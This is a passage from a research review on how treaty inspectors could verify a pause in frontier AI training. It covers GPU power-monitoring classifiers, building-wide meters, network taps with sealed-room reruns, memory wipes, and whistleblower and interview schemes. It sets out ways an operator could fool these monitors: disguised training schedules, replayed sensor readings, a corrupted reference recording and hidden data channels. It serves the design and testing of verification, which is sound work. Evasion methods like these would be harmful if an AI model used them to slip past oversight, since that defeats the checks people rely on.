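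Rahman and Tajdari's software took readings once a second from sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. It recorded nine values, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier correctly classified 98.2 percent of the 30-second windows. It flagged 98.9 percent of the windows with training and 3.06 percent of those without. When they fitted it to eight of the chip models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was more than 99 percent accurate.

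The built-in sensors cost almost nothing to use, but the operator's software reports their readings. An operator could replay readings from permitted work while the chip did something else. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware that signs the readings. Inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own clamp on the cable, but they would need access to the inside of the servers and would probably have to keep staff at the site.

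### When the operator disguises the training

Both teams also acted as an operator trying to disguise training as something else. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then refitted the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The original classifier, fitted only to ordinary work, caught some disguises every time but missed one completely. Once fitted to a disguise, the classifier caught it every time.

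A real operator would probably use a disguise that the inspectors had not seen. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left out each family of disguises in turn when fitting the classifier, then measured how often it still caught that family. It caught 17 of the 20 families at least 87 percent of the time, but it caught the hardest only 43 percent of the time. They had designed that one with full knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked. Disguises that spread training over several chips were caught at least 99.6 percent of the time, perhaps because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more evidence.

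Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training in another 680 recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it without examples of that disguise. It detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time. A separate test for the brief drop in current during a weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent, but caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set the test. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

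Fitting a classifier to disguised training can also make it worse at recognizing permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, refitted two versions of the Gargiulo–Kulp classifier from their published data and tested both on his own recordings. The version fitted to disguised training labeled all the permitted prompt processing as training. The other version mislabeled only 2.4 percent of it but completely missed one run in which he had hidden training alongside inference. His refitted classifiers were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on the original data, so his equipment may explain part of the problem. Still, an inspectorate that built its classifier in its own laboratory would face the same risk, and it could not predict from the laboratory results which kind of error to expect.

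### One meter for a whole data center

Inspectors could put one meter on a building's main power supply instead of fitting a sensor to every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter. In their model, one large job uses 90 percent of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background. The large job is either permitted inference or a forbidden training run.

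The beat of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links clog, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method that sonar operators use to follow the hum of a moving ship. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

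score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of frames

The penalty for jumps lets the path follow a beat that drifts slowly but stops it from hopping between random peaks. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of permitted five-minute windows raised an alarm, the tracker caught at least 96 percent of windows with undisguised training, even when the beat drifted widely. The detection rate of the better of two fixed-frequency tests fell from 98 percent to 23 percent under moderate drift. A fairly ordinary meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

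Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises at 46 settings in all, and the tracker detected at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of them. Only one disguise, in two extreme forms, hid more than half of the windows. One form hid 73 percent, but training needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. The other hid 55 percent and needed 267 percent more. They measured the extra compute on a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so the amount needed at full scale could be quite different.

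A forbidden run would last much longer than five minutes, so they also combined the windows over a day. The method turns each window into a number that is large if the window looks unusual and multiplies the numbers together. If a fraction p of permitted windows score at least as high as the one observed, the number is

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window in the top 1 percent scores 5, and an ordinary one scores about 0.7. An alarm sounds when the product of the scores passes 1,000, which would take five top-1-percent windows in a row. At a compliant site each score averages 1, so the product has at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever reaching 1,000, provided that the windows are independent and the simulation resembles the site.

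When runs used the more expensive form of the disguise, the day-long test caught all of them within six hours. With the cheaper form, it caught 44 percent within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13 percent would have escaped no matter how long the monitors watched, because their windows looked too much like inference for the product to grow.

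The method also responds to anything else that makes power use rise and fall at regular intervals. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that involve no training, including a repetitive scientific program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals and the cycling of a chip's power controller. Three classifiers, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, all labeled at least 97 percent of the recordings of every such load as training. Monitors could keep a list of harmless repeating patterns at each site, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training match one of them.

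### Comparing a chip with its declared work

In Kimpson's November experiment, the monitor learned to recognize the declared work, rather than AI training, and raised an alarm at anything else. Inspectors using this method would not have to guess how an operator might disguise training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it ran a small model with 168 million weights. The declared inference work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The monitor scored overlapping five-second windows of current, each starting one second after the last, and sounded an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were too high. On the test day, Kimpson hid training in the declared work for periods of 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes he evaluated, typically within 3 seconds. An alarm was already active at the start of 47 of them, but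 he counted these as caught because the monitor stayed mostly quiet in the gaps between episodes.

The method depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. A monitor like that is useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. Other errors gave no warning. Kimpson used one set of recordings to define normal power use and another to set the alarm threshold. In one trial, idle time appeared only in the second set. It registered as abnormal, so the threshold was set high enough to let it pass, which also let hidden training pass. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work.

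An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by running even a small amount of training while inspectors made their recordings. Inspectors can test for a broken monitor by running known training themselves. In the trial with the misplaced idle time, the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of known training, while a working monitor flagged all of it. But when Kimpson corrupted the threshold with a little training, the monitor still flagged nearly all undisguised training and missed a disguised run. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and also test with disguised training.

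They would also have to repeat the recordings. A reference taken from about four minutes of one day's work flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. A commercial data center runs many models and changes them often, and each would need its own recordings. Kimpson did not test how much the recording effort would grow.

### Counting the false alarms

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would produce more if inspectors treated every flagged window as an alarm. Its false alarm rate of 3.06 percent per 30-second window comes to 3.7 an hour for each chip, or about 367,000 an hour across the site.

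The figure of 11,400 is very uncertain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm came while it was idle. The monitor raised no alarms during permitted inference, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The true number for a busy site could be close to zero or in the hundreds of thousands.

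To keep false alarms at a site with 100,000 chips down to one a day, each chip would have to average no more than one every 274 years. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 chip-days without a false alarm. A laboratory with one chip would need about 820 years to collect that much data, but the full site would need only three days, so the false alarm rate is best tested in a working data center.

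Inspectors need not respond to alarms from single chips, though, because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. If false alarms came at Kimpson's rate, lasted ten seconds each and occurred independently across chips, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. A hidden run on 1,000 chips could add up to 1,000 more. A threshold of 100 chips in alarm at once would almost never be met by chance and would still catch the run. It would not filter out false alarms with a common cause, such as a software update that changed the current in thousands of chips at once.

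The building-wide meter has a much lower false-alarm rate. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, it raised three false alarms, consistent with the intended rate of 0.1 percent. The number of false alarms per year depends on how many sites inspectors monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount and includes sites that do no AI work. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud companies alone at the end of 2025. The narrowest list, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. The table assumes one real violation a year, with an 87 percent chance of detection.

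| Sites monitored | Number | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sites listed by Epoch AI | 75 | 27 | 3% |
| Data centers above 10 MW, low estimate | 335 | 122 | 0.7% |
| Data centers above 10 MW, high estimate | 1,325 | 484 | 0.2% |
| Large sites of the biggest cloud companies | 1,360 | 496 | 0.2% |

These totals assume that inspectors restart the test every day. If they never restarted it, 1,325 sites would produce only one or two false alarms in all, because the 0.1 percent limit applies to a whole period of monitoring, however long. But the test would become very slow to detect training that began later. The running product typically shrinks by almost a fifth with each window of permitted work, so after a month even undisguised training would need more than a day and a half to push it past 1,000. The simulations do not show this delay because the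 training in them began when the monitoring did.

### What follow-up checks change

If fewer than 1 percent of alarms are real, an alarm is only a reason to investigate further. If each follow-up took two inspectors three days, 122 to 484 alarms a year would require about 730 to 2,900 person-days. The upper figure is close to the 2,700 person-days of routine inspection that nuclear safeguards allow at a single large plutonium plant, so the work would be manageable.

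A good second check would also make the remaining alarms much more reliable. If it cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and confirmed 90 percent of the true ones, 122 false alarms would fall to about one, and roughly 40 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. If there were 484 false alarms to begin with, about 14 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the second check fails for different reasons than the first. A scientific program that resembles training on one power meter will resemble it on another, so the second check has to use other evidence, such as the operator's records or a rerun of the declared work on trusted chips.

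Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimate how much such reruns add. They ask how much hidden computing a site's total energy use could conceal. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest thing for an operator to disguise, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But a meter shows only the sum

E = (a × A) + (b × B) + E₀

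where A is the number of declared operations, B is the number of hidden ones, a and b are the energy each kind uses per operation, and E₀ is the energy for everything else. On an A100, a declared operation in a common number format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the data. A hidden one could cost as little as 0.51. Inspectors who do not know the exact cost of the declared work have to allow for the highest, and the difference could pay for a great deal of hidden work.

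In the worst case, inspectors could not use the energy total to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a simpler format that runs faster. It also assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. Even so, a schedule that the researchers constructed hid work equal to 0.41 on the same scale. When inspectors could rerun the declared work under the conditions they had observed, and the rules limited the operator in other ways, the worst-case figure fell to 0.059.

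If the same fractions applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, hidden work at 0.41 of peak capacity would reach the Scher treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. Even at 0.059, the tightest bound, it would take only about 20 days, though a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than five years.

Inspectors would need some measure of how much computation a job uses if the rules allowed small training jobs, as the Scher treaty does below 10^22 FLOP. The building-wide tracker would also detect the regular pattern in a permitted job's power use, and it cannot measure how large the job is.

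### From one chip to a real data center

None of these studies measured a hidden training run in a working data center. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, as did Kimpson and colleagues, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight in a single machine. A single chip does not show the strong beat in power use that thousands of chips produce as they wait for one another, so the single-chip results cannot confirm that a meter on the building would detect it. The simulation contains the beat because Kimpson and colleagues built it in. They based its model of training on published measurements, but they designed the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 0.1 percent.

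Large sites may also have batteries that smooth their power use to help the electricity grid. These could even out the regular rise and fall in power use from training before it reached the meter, even if the operator had nothing to hide. Inspectors could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

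All the measured chips came from Nvidia. A pause that bound the United States and China would also have to cover Google's and Huawei's chips, whose electrical current and built-in sensors may behave differently. Small research teams designed the disguises, and those in Kimpson's experiment did not adapt to the monitor. A government with months to prepare and its own chips to practice on could probably develop better disguises, but it would have to make them work on thousands of chips at once, which no one has tried in public.

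Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to record the power used by many chips during real training, but they do not yet have the equipment. A company with a large data center could host the test. It could also let outsiders monitor several weeks of ordinary inference, which would give the first measured false-alarm rate for a site of that size.

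## Checking what declared chips have computed

A power meter may suggest that a data center is training a model, but it cannot show which job the chips ran. Inspectors could find out by reading the operator's files, but few companies or governments would accept that, because the files include the model's weights, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Engineers have therefore designed systems that would let a rival check what the chips computed without seeing the files.

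### From the cable to the secure room

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes such a system for two governments that expect each other to cheat and spy. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the Scher treaty also originated. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

The operator first divides its chips into units of perhaps a few hundred and leaves each unit with a single monitored connection to the outside. A network tap on that connection contains a splitter, made by fusing two strands of optical fiber so that light in one also enters the other. This gives the tap a copy of everything that passes, including users' questions, the model's answers and file transfers.

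The verifier, the government doing the checking, never receives this copy. The tap turns each group of data packets into a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the data. Anyone with the same data can calculate the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The verifier stores the hashes and the operator stores the data. If the operator later changed even one character to hide something, the data would no longer match the stored hash.

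The operator needs to know that the verifier's tap is not leaking secrets. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator recalculates the hashes to check them. A malicious tap could still hide data in the timing of its signal or in slight variations of the light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, then sends it on at random intervals.

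Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks to check the data behind them. The operator sends the data and a description of the job into a sealed room in its own data center. The room has at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each compares the data with the hashes, reruns the job and checks whether it broke the rules. Only a pass or fail leaves the room, and only if the computers agree on it.

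Rerunning a job quickly requires AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to be sure they have not been sabotaged. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the job's inputs but not the output the operator claims to have obtained. A much simpler computer then compares the chip's output with the claimed one. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match without access to the claimed output.

An operator who cannot produce data that match a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a lie or a technical fault. If the computers in the room produce different results, they release nothing and investigators step in. The verifier could still leak one bit of information by deliberately making its computer produce a different result. The parties would have to agree in advance how many such mismatches to tolerate.

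### How many checks are enough

Rerunning every job would take about as much computing as the operator did in the first place, so the verifier reruns a random sample. As with repeated inspections, if a fraction f of the work is illicit and every illicit piece fails its check, n checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% is illicit | Chance of detection if 0.1% is illicit |
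|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of jobs, so three hundred checks provide as much information about a billion jobs as about a million.

These odds favor the verifier even under the Scher treaty's low ceiling. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s does about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use 29 percent of one day's capacity. The operator could spread it over a month by using 1 percent of the site, or over nearly ten months by using 0.1 percent. Spreading it out would not help, because a slower run would be subject to more days of checks. In either case, eleven random checks a day would have about a 95 percent chance of catching the run before it finished, if all the pieces were the same size.

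There could still be many false alarms. Eleven checks a day at each of the 75 sites on Epoch AI's list would total about 300,000 a year. If one in a thousand failed for technical reasons, inspectors would have to explain about 300 mismatches a year. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on an investigation to determine whether error or cheating caused a mismatch, but has not worked out what it would involve.

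### What the formula takes for granted

The formula covers only work that leaves a trace in the record, and a tap records only what enters and leaves a unit. A unit of 300 H100s could therefore train a model between customers' requests without the training appearing in the record, and reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months.

To use the new model elsewhere, the operator would have to get its weights out. If it sent them through the tap, the traffic would not match a rerun of the declared work. It could instead try radio signals or the power lines, but Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could hold hidden channels to around a kilobit a second. At that speed, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. Someone could carry the weights out on a storage drive much faster, so the system also needs guards and cameras.

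Verifiers could also wipe each unit's memory periodically, so that a half-trained model could not build up inside. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports on experiments with a tray of H200s. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. If the machine had kept any other data, it would not have room for all the numbers. Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes.

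The results fell well short of that. By one reader's account, wiping a whole rack would take about 24 hours and still leave more than 100 terabytes unwiped, because storage drives have spare space that ordinary software cannot reach. That is enough space for about a hundred copies of a trillion-weight model. Moving the drives out of the racks might solve much of the problem.

Reruns also have to reproduce the original results. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips can add in a different order depending on how many requests they handle together, so a rerun may not give exactly the same answer.

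Cankaya proposes that operators log the number of requests in each batch, the chip type, the software and other settings, and has used such information to reproduce a small model's arithmetic exactly. A commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the draft version posted for discussion, called doing this across a whole fleet a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" that would drive work to unmonitored chips. The developers DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly already train with reproducible software, and Thinking Machines puts the overhead at 5 percent. The objection is therefore weaker for a company that writes its own software than for a cloud provider whose customers run thousands of different programs.

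A perfect rerun confirms that the declared program ran, but not that the rules allowed it. An operator might declare a program that looks like inference but slowly trains a model, a problem that reviewers of Plan A have stressed. No method can classify every possible program correctly. The rules could instead allow only approved models running on approved inference software, or they could cap the data and computing that any one output may depend on. A million tokens of text take up about two megabytes, while a training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much. An operator who split the run into small jobs would have to carry the half-trained model from each job to the next, and that file is far larger than the cap.

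### Proofs that need no secure room

Cankaya's backup plan is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a certain output. The verifier's computers would never handle the operator's data.

Such proofs are slow to produce. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Proving every request this way would be impractical, but the operator would only have to prove the ones the verifier picked. Cankaya estimates that a company with 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day by setting aside 100 of them. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the recorded requests had broken the rules.

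If the trend measured on small models continues, a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. Rounding is another obstacle, because the proofs work with whole numbers and nobody has an efficient way to make them match a large model's rounded arithmetic exactly.

### Why rivals may distrust each other's chips

All this equipment would be unnecessary if chips could keep reliable records of their own work. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a record of every job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data, so a verifier could test a model without either side seeing the other's files. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run safety tests with Anthropic.

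Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips could give the clearest view of a chip's work, but they doubt that today's versions would stop a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

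China would also have to trust that chips designed in America had no hidden functions, and the United States would have to trust the same of Huawei's chips. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip just by changing the impurities in its silicon, which adds no parts and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

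Devices outside the chip avoid part of this difficulty because each side can supply its own. Both sides then need to trust only a few simple parts, such as fiber splitters, which have no electronics and which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Technicians can also add these devices to chips that are already running.

The cost of network taps depends on where they are placed. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the center cost. Tapping the traffic between chips is much harder because there is far more of it. A pause would help because inference can run in small units whose outside traffic is mostly text. If the rules allowed large training runs, monitors would have to tap the links between chips or treat a whole cluster as one unit.

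### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification rather than relying on any one of these methods. Each layer could in principle cover all four verification tasks set out earlier.

| Layer | Main strength | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Direct view of code and data | Weak security, and suppliers that the verifier may not trust |
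| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, and an operator might craft data to fool a partial rerun |
| Whistleblower programs | Need little new technology | Depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Need little new technology | Staff may lie successfully |
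| National intelligence | May work without the other side's cooperation | Hard for third parties to check |

The taps and sensors are less independent of each other than the last three layers are, because both would need a small cluster of trusted computers to analyze what they collect. If an operator compromised that cluster, both layers would fail. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around all three technical layers until there is substantial progress on the open problems. An early agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on people.

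### Two pilots

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. The reruns use DiFR, a statistical test that checks whether an output could have come from the declared model and tolerates small rounding differences. This tolerance makes the system easier to install, but it leaves an operator some room to hide information in the differences.

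The startup Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project to test a monitoring system against attacks, using two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to confirm where the chips are, how they are being used and which model they have loaded. Lucid will build and repair it, while the institute tries to break it, following a plan that Lucid does not review in advance. The institute's attackers will try to fake power readings, forge a chip's identity and tamper with the hardware. The results will be published even if they are bad for Lucid.

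One of the project's targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. An error of that size could still hide a forbidden run at the 10,000-chip site described earlier. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody knows how to scale the system to 100,000 chips, and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

Lucid Computing announced *Fides*, an open-source testbed for the same approach, before the attacks had produced any findings. *Fides* reports that Amodo's own progress review of 17 engineering workstreams found four active, seven not on track and six not started. According to Lucid's summary, those not on track include securing the rerun computers and installing taps, and nobody has started trying to break a rerun system.

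AI companies have their own reasons to want some of these tools, since customers and auditors would like to know that the model answering them is the one that passed its safety tests. Anthropic has committed to a prototype that would tie each output to a particular set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

### When the tools might be ready

Estimates of how long it would take to prepare such checks range from weeks to years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data center computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Its scheme needs simple monitoring hardware in every data center, plus one additional data center, checked by both sides, to run the confidential tests. The report deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers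 will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

Plan A has a more optimistic timeline. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, but the post's author has recommended grants to groups building it, so the estimate is not neutral. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the vast majority of methods need years of research, but that physical inspections can often substitute for them.

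The shortest figures are for much smaller tasks. Cankaya sets a deployment time of weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Once a tap works in a laboratory, engineers still have to make it withstand attacks by a hostile state and then install it at every large site. Amodo's review gives poor grades mainly to these later stages, so the longer estimates look more realistic for a treaty.

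More engineering time would not by itself settle how much secrecy each side would give up. Reviewers of Plan A have asked what might leak from the computer a verifier uses to rerun declared work. Limiting that computer's output to one kilobit a second would protect a large model's weights, but a valuable training method might fit on ten pages of text, which would get out in about four minutes at that rate.

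### Switching chips off in the meantime

If governments wanted a pause before these tools were ready, they could switch off most AI chips. Inspectors would count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras. A power meter would be much more useful than at a working site, because inspectors would no longer need it to distinguish training from inference. At a site with 100,000 H100s, restarting even 1 percent of the chips would add a megawatt to the power use of a building that should be drawing very little.

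The idle chips at such a site would be worth about $3 billion, and users would lose the services those chips had provided. But operators would have a strong reason to help finish the monitoring tools.

Governments could let some chips run sooner by cutting the fast connections between them. Training relies on these connections because chips exchange huge updates to the model's weights, while a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* points out that monitors would only need to measure how much data passes and how fast, without reading it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments could securely limit connections to 100 kilobits a second with one year's notice. It says reruns are probably feasible in that time, but memory wipes may be impractical.

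At 100 kilobits a second, sending one full update to a trillion-weight model would take about two and a half years. Compressing the update a hundredfold would cut this to nine days, but training takes many updates. The limit would also block services that produce video, which is one of the open questions about Plan A.

Slow connections between groups of chips do not stop training within a group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of isolated groups of 128 chips. If the chips were H100s, each group would need about 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven months to reach 10^24. Under the Scher treaty, the groups would have to be smaller, or the chips would have to stay off until monitors could check the work inside each group.

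## Monitoring research with inspectors and AI reviewers

Chip counts, power meters and reruns limit how much training a party can do, but a party could stay within those limits and still make progress by finding better methods. The Scher treaty therefore restricts research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) catalogs 28 ways to verify such restrictions, without deciding which research a treaty should forbid.

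### Research that fits on eight chips

Much AI research needs little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Using the paper that introduced each innovation, he added up the operations its experiments took and estimated the power of the chips. About half of the innovations were developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, was developed on a machine less than a tenth as powerful as one H100.

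Eight H100s cost about $250,000, and the Scher treaty would let an owner keep up to 16 of them outside monitored sites. About half of the innovations also used no more than roughly 10^21 operations in total, a tenth of the treaty's threshold for requiring approval. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, eight H100s would perform that many in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

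Barnett looked only at pretraining, and he counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, some later tests at larger scale, and anything companies kept secret. The innovations therefore took more computing than he counted, although researchers under a strict limit would probably waste less. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, a typical such innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP.

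Scher adds that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. A group that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually have to test its ideas on more hardware, which monitors have a better chance of finding.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue despite the pause. He sorts the mechanisms by what they would monitor.

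| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; leaders' public orders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organizations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work computers; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; records that inspectors can request; tests for unexplained gains in AI ability; controlled workplaces |
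| Use of declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what users ask and models answer; review of training data; monitoring of chips for forbidden experiments; a rule that chips run only approved models |
| Spread of methods (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing the spread of such AI; protecting existing algorithms and data |

The leaders' orders, the training for researchers and the three measures against the spread of methods make violations less likely but do not reveal them, so these five are not verification in the usual sense. One example is a rule limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data, which should leave the model poor at AI research.

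Reviewing training runs can reveal methods invented in secret, because a method can take far less compute to invent than to use at scale. A covert group might develop a better algorithm on eight hidden chips, but it would want a large data center to train a frontier model with it. If every large data center available to the group were monitored, reviewers there could notice the undeclared algorithm. The check fails if the group also has a large hidden site.

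AI companies already run classifiers on users' conversations to detect prohibited uses. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list of prohibited uses. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifier covered every conversation would be much harder.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against covert projects, and automated review to work best at declared companies. He guesses informally that making the research illegal would by itself reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. He calls this estimate speculative, and the reduction would depend on whether people found the penalties credible.

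### Whistleblowers and interviews

The people running a secret project have to trust everyone who knows about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out people such as data center builders. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent. A government would also pick those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely.

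Automation further reduces the number of people who might witness a violation, because AI systems can do work that once took a team of engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train their AI engineering systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but the people who did so would know about the violation.

Scher models rewards for informants on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government with a secret AI project would pay no such penalty, so the parties to a treaty would need another source of money to fund rewards. Informants might also have to leave the country, so Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their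 employer's declarations, so that they could recognize false statements, and having inspectors meet them regularly in person.

Inspectors can also question people who have not come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Before the 2003 war in Iraq, the Security Council gave United Nations inspectors there a similar right, but they found it difficult to use. By January 28 they had requested private interviews with 16 Iraqis, and none had taken place (IAEA 2003). In the two latest cases, the person had insisted on having a witness. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that the inspectors had managed three private interviews without a tape recorder.

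The IAEA, which handled the nuclear side, had a list of 430 key technical staff from Iraq and interviewed 17 people. Only two agreed to talk in private without being taped. Even so, the agency said in a report quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry that most of the interviews had significantly helped it understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities.

Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee interviews to prevent mistreatment. Experience in Iraq counts against this, because inspectors there believed that government minders were keeping scientists from speaking freely. Interviews abroad would avoid the minders, but the IAEA found that it first had to consider the consent of scientists' families, their protection and possible asylum.

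A right to inspect can also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Inspectors who stay

Auditors could work full time inside the companies most able to break the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They watch daily operations and check compliance, so the operator does not go unwatched between visits. These inspectors work for the US government, but a pause between rival countries would need foreign inspectors.

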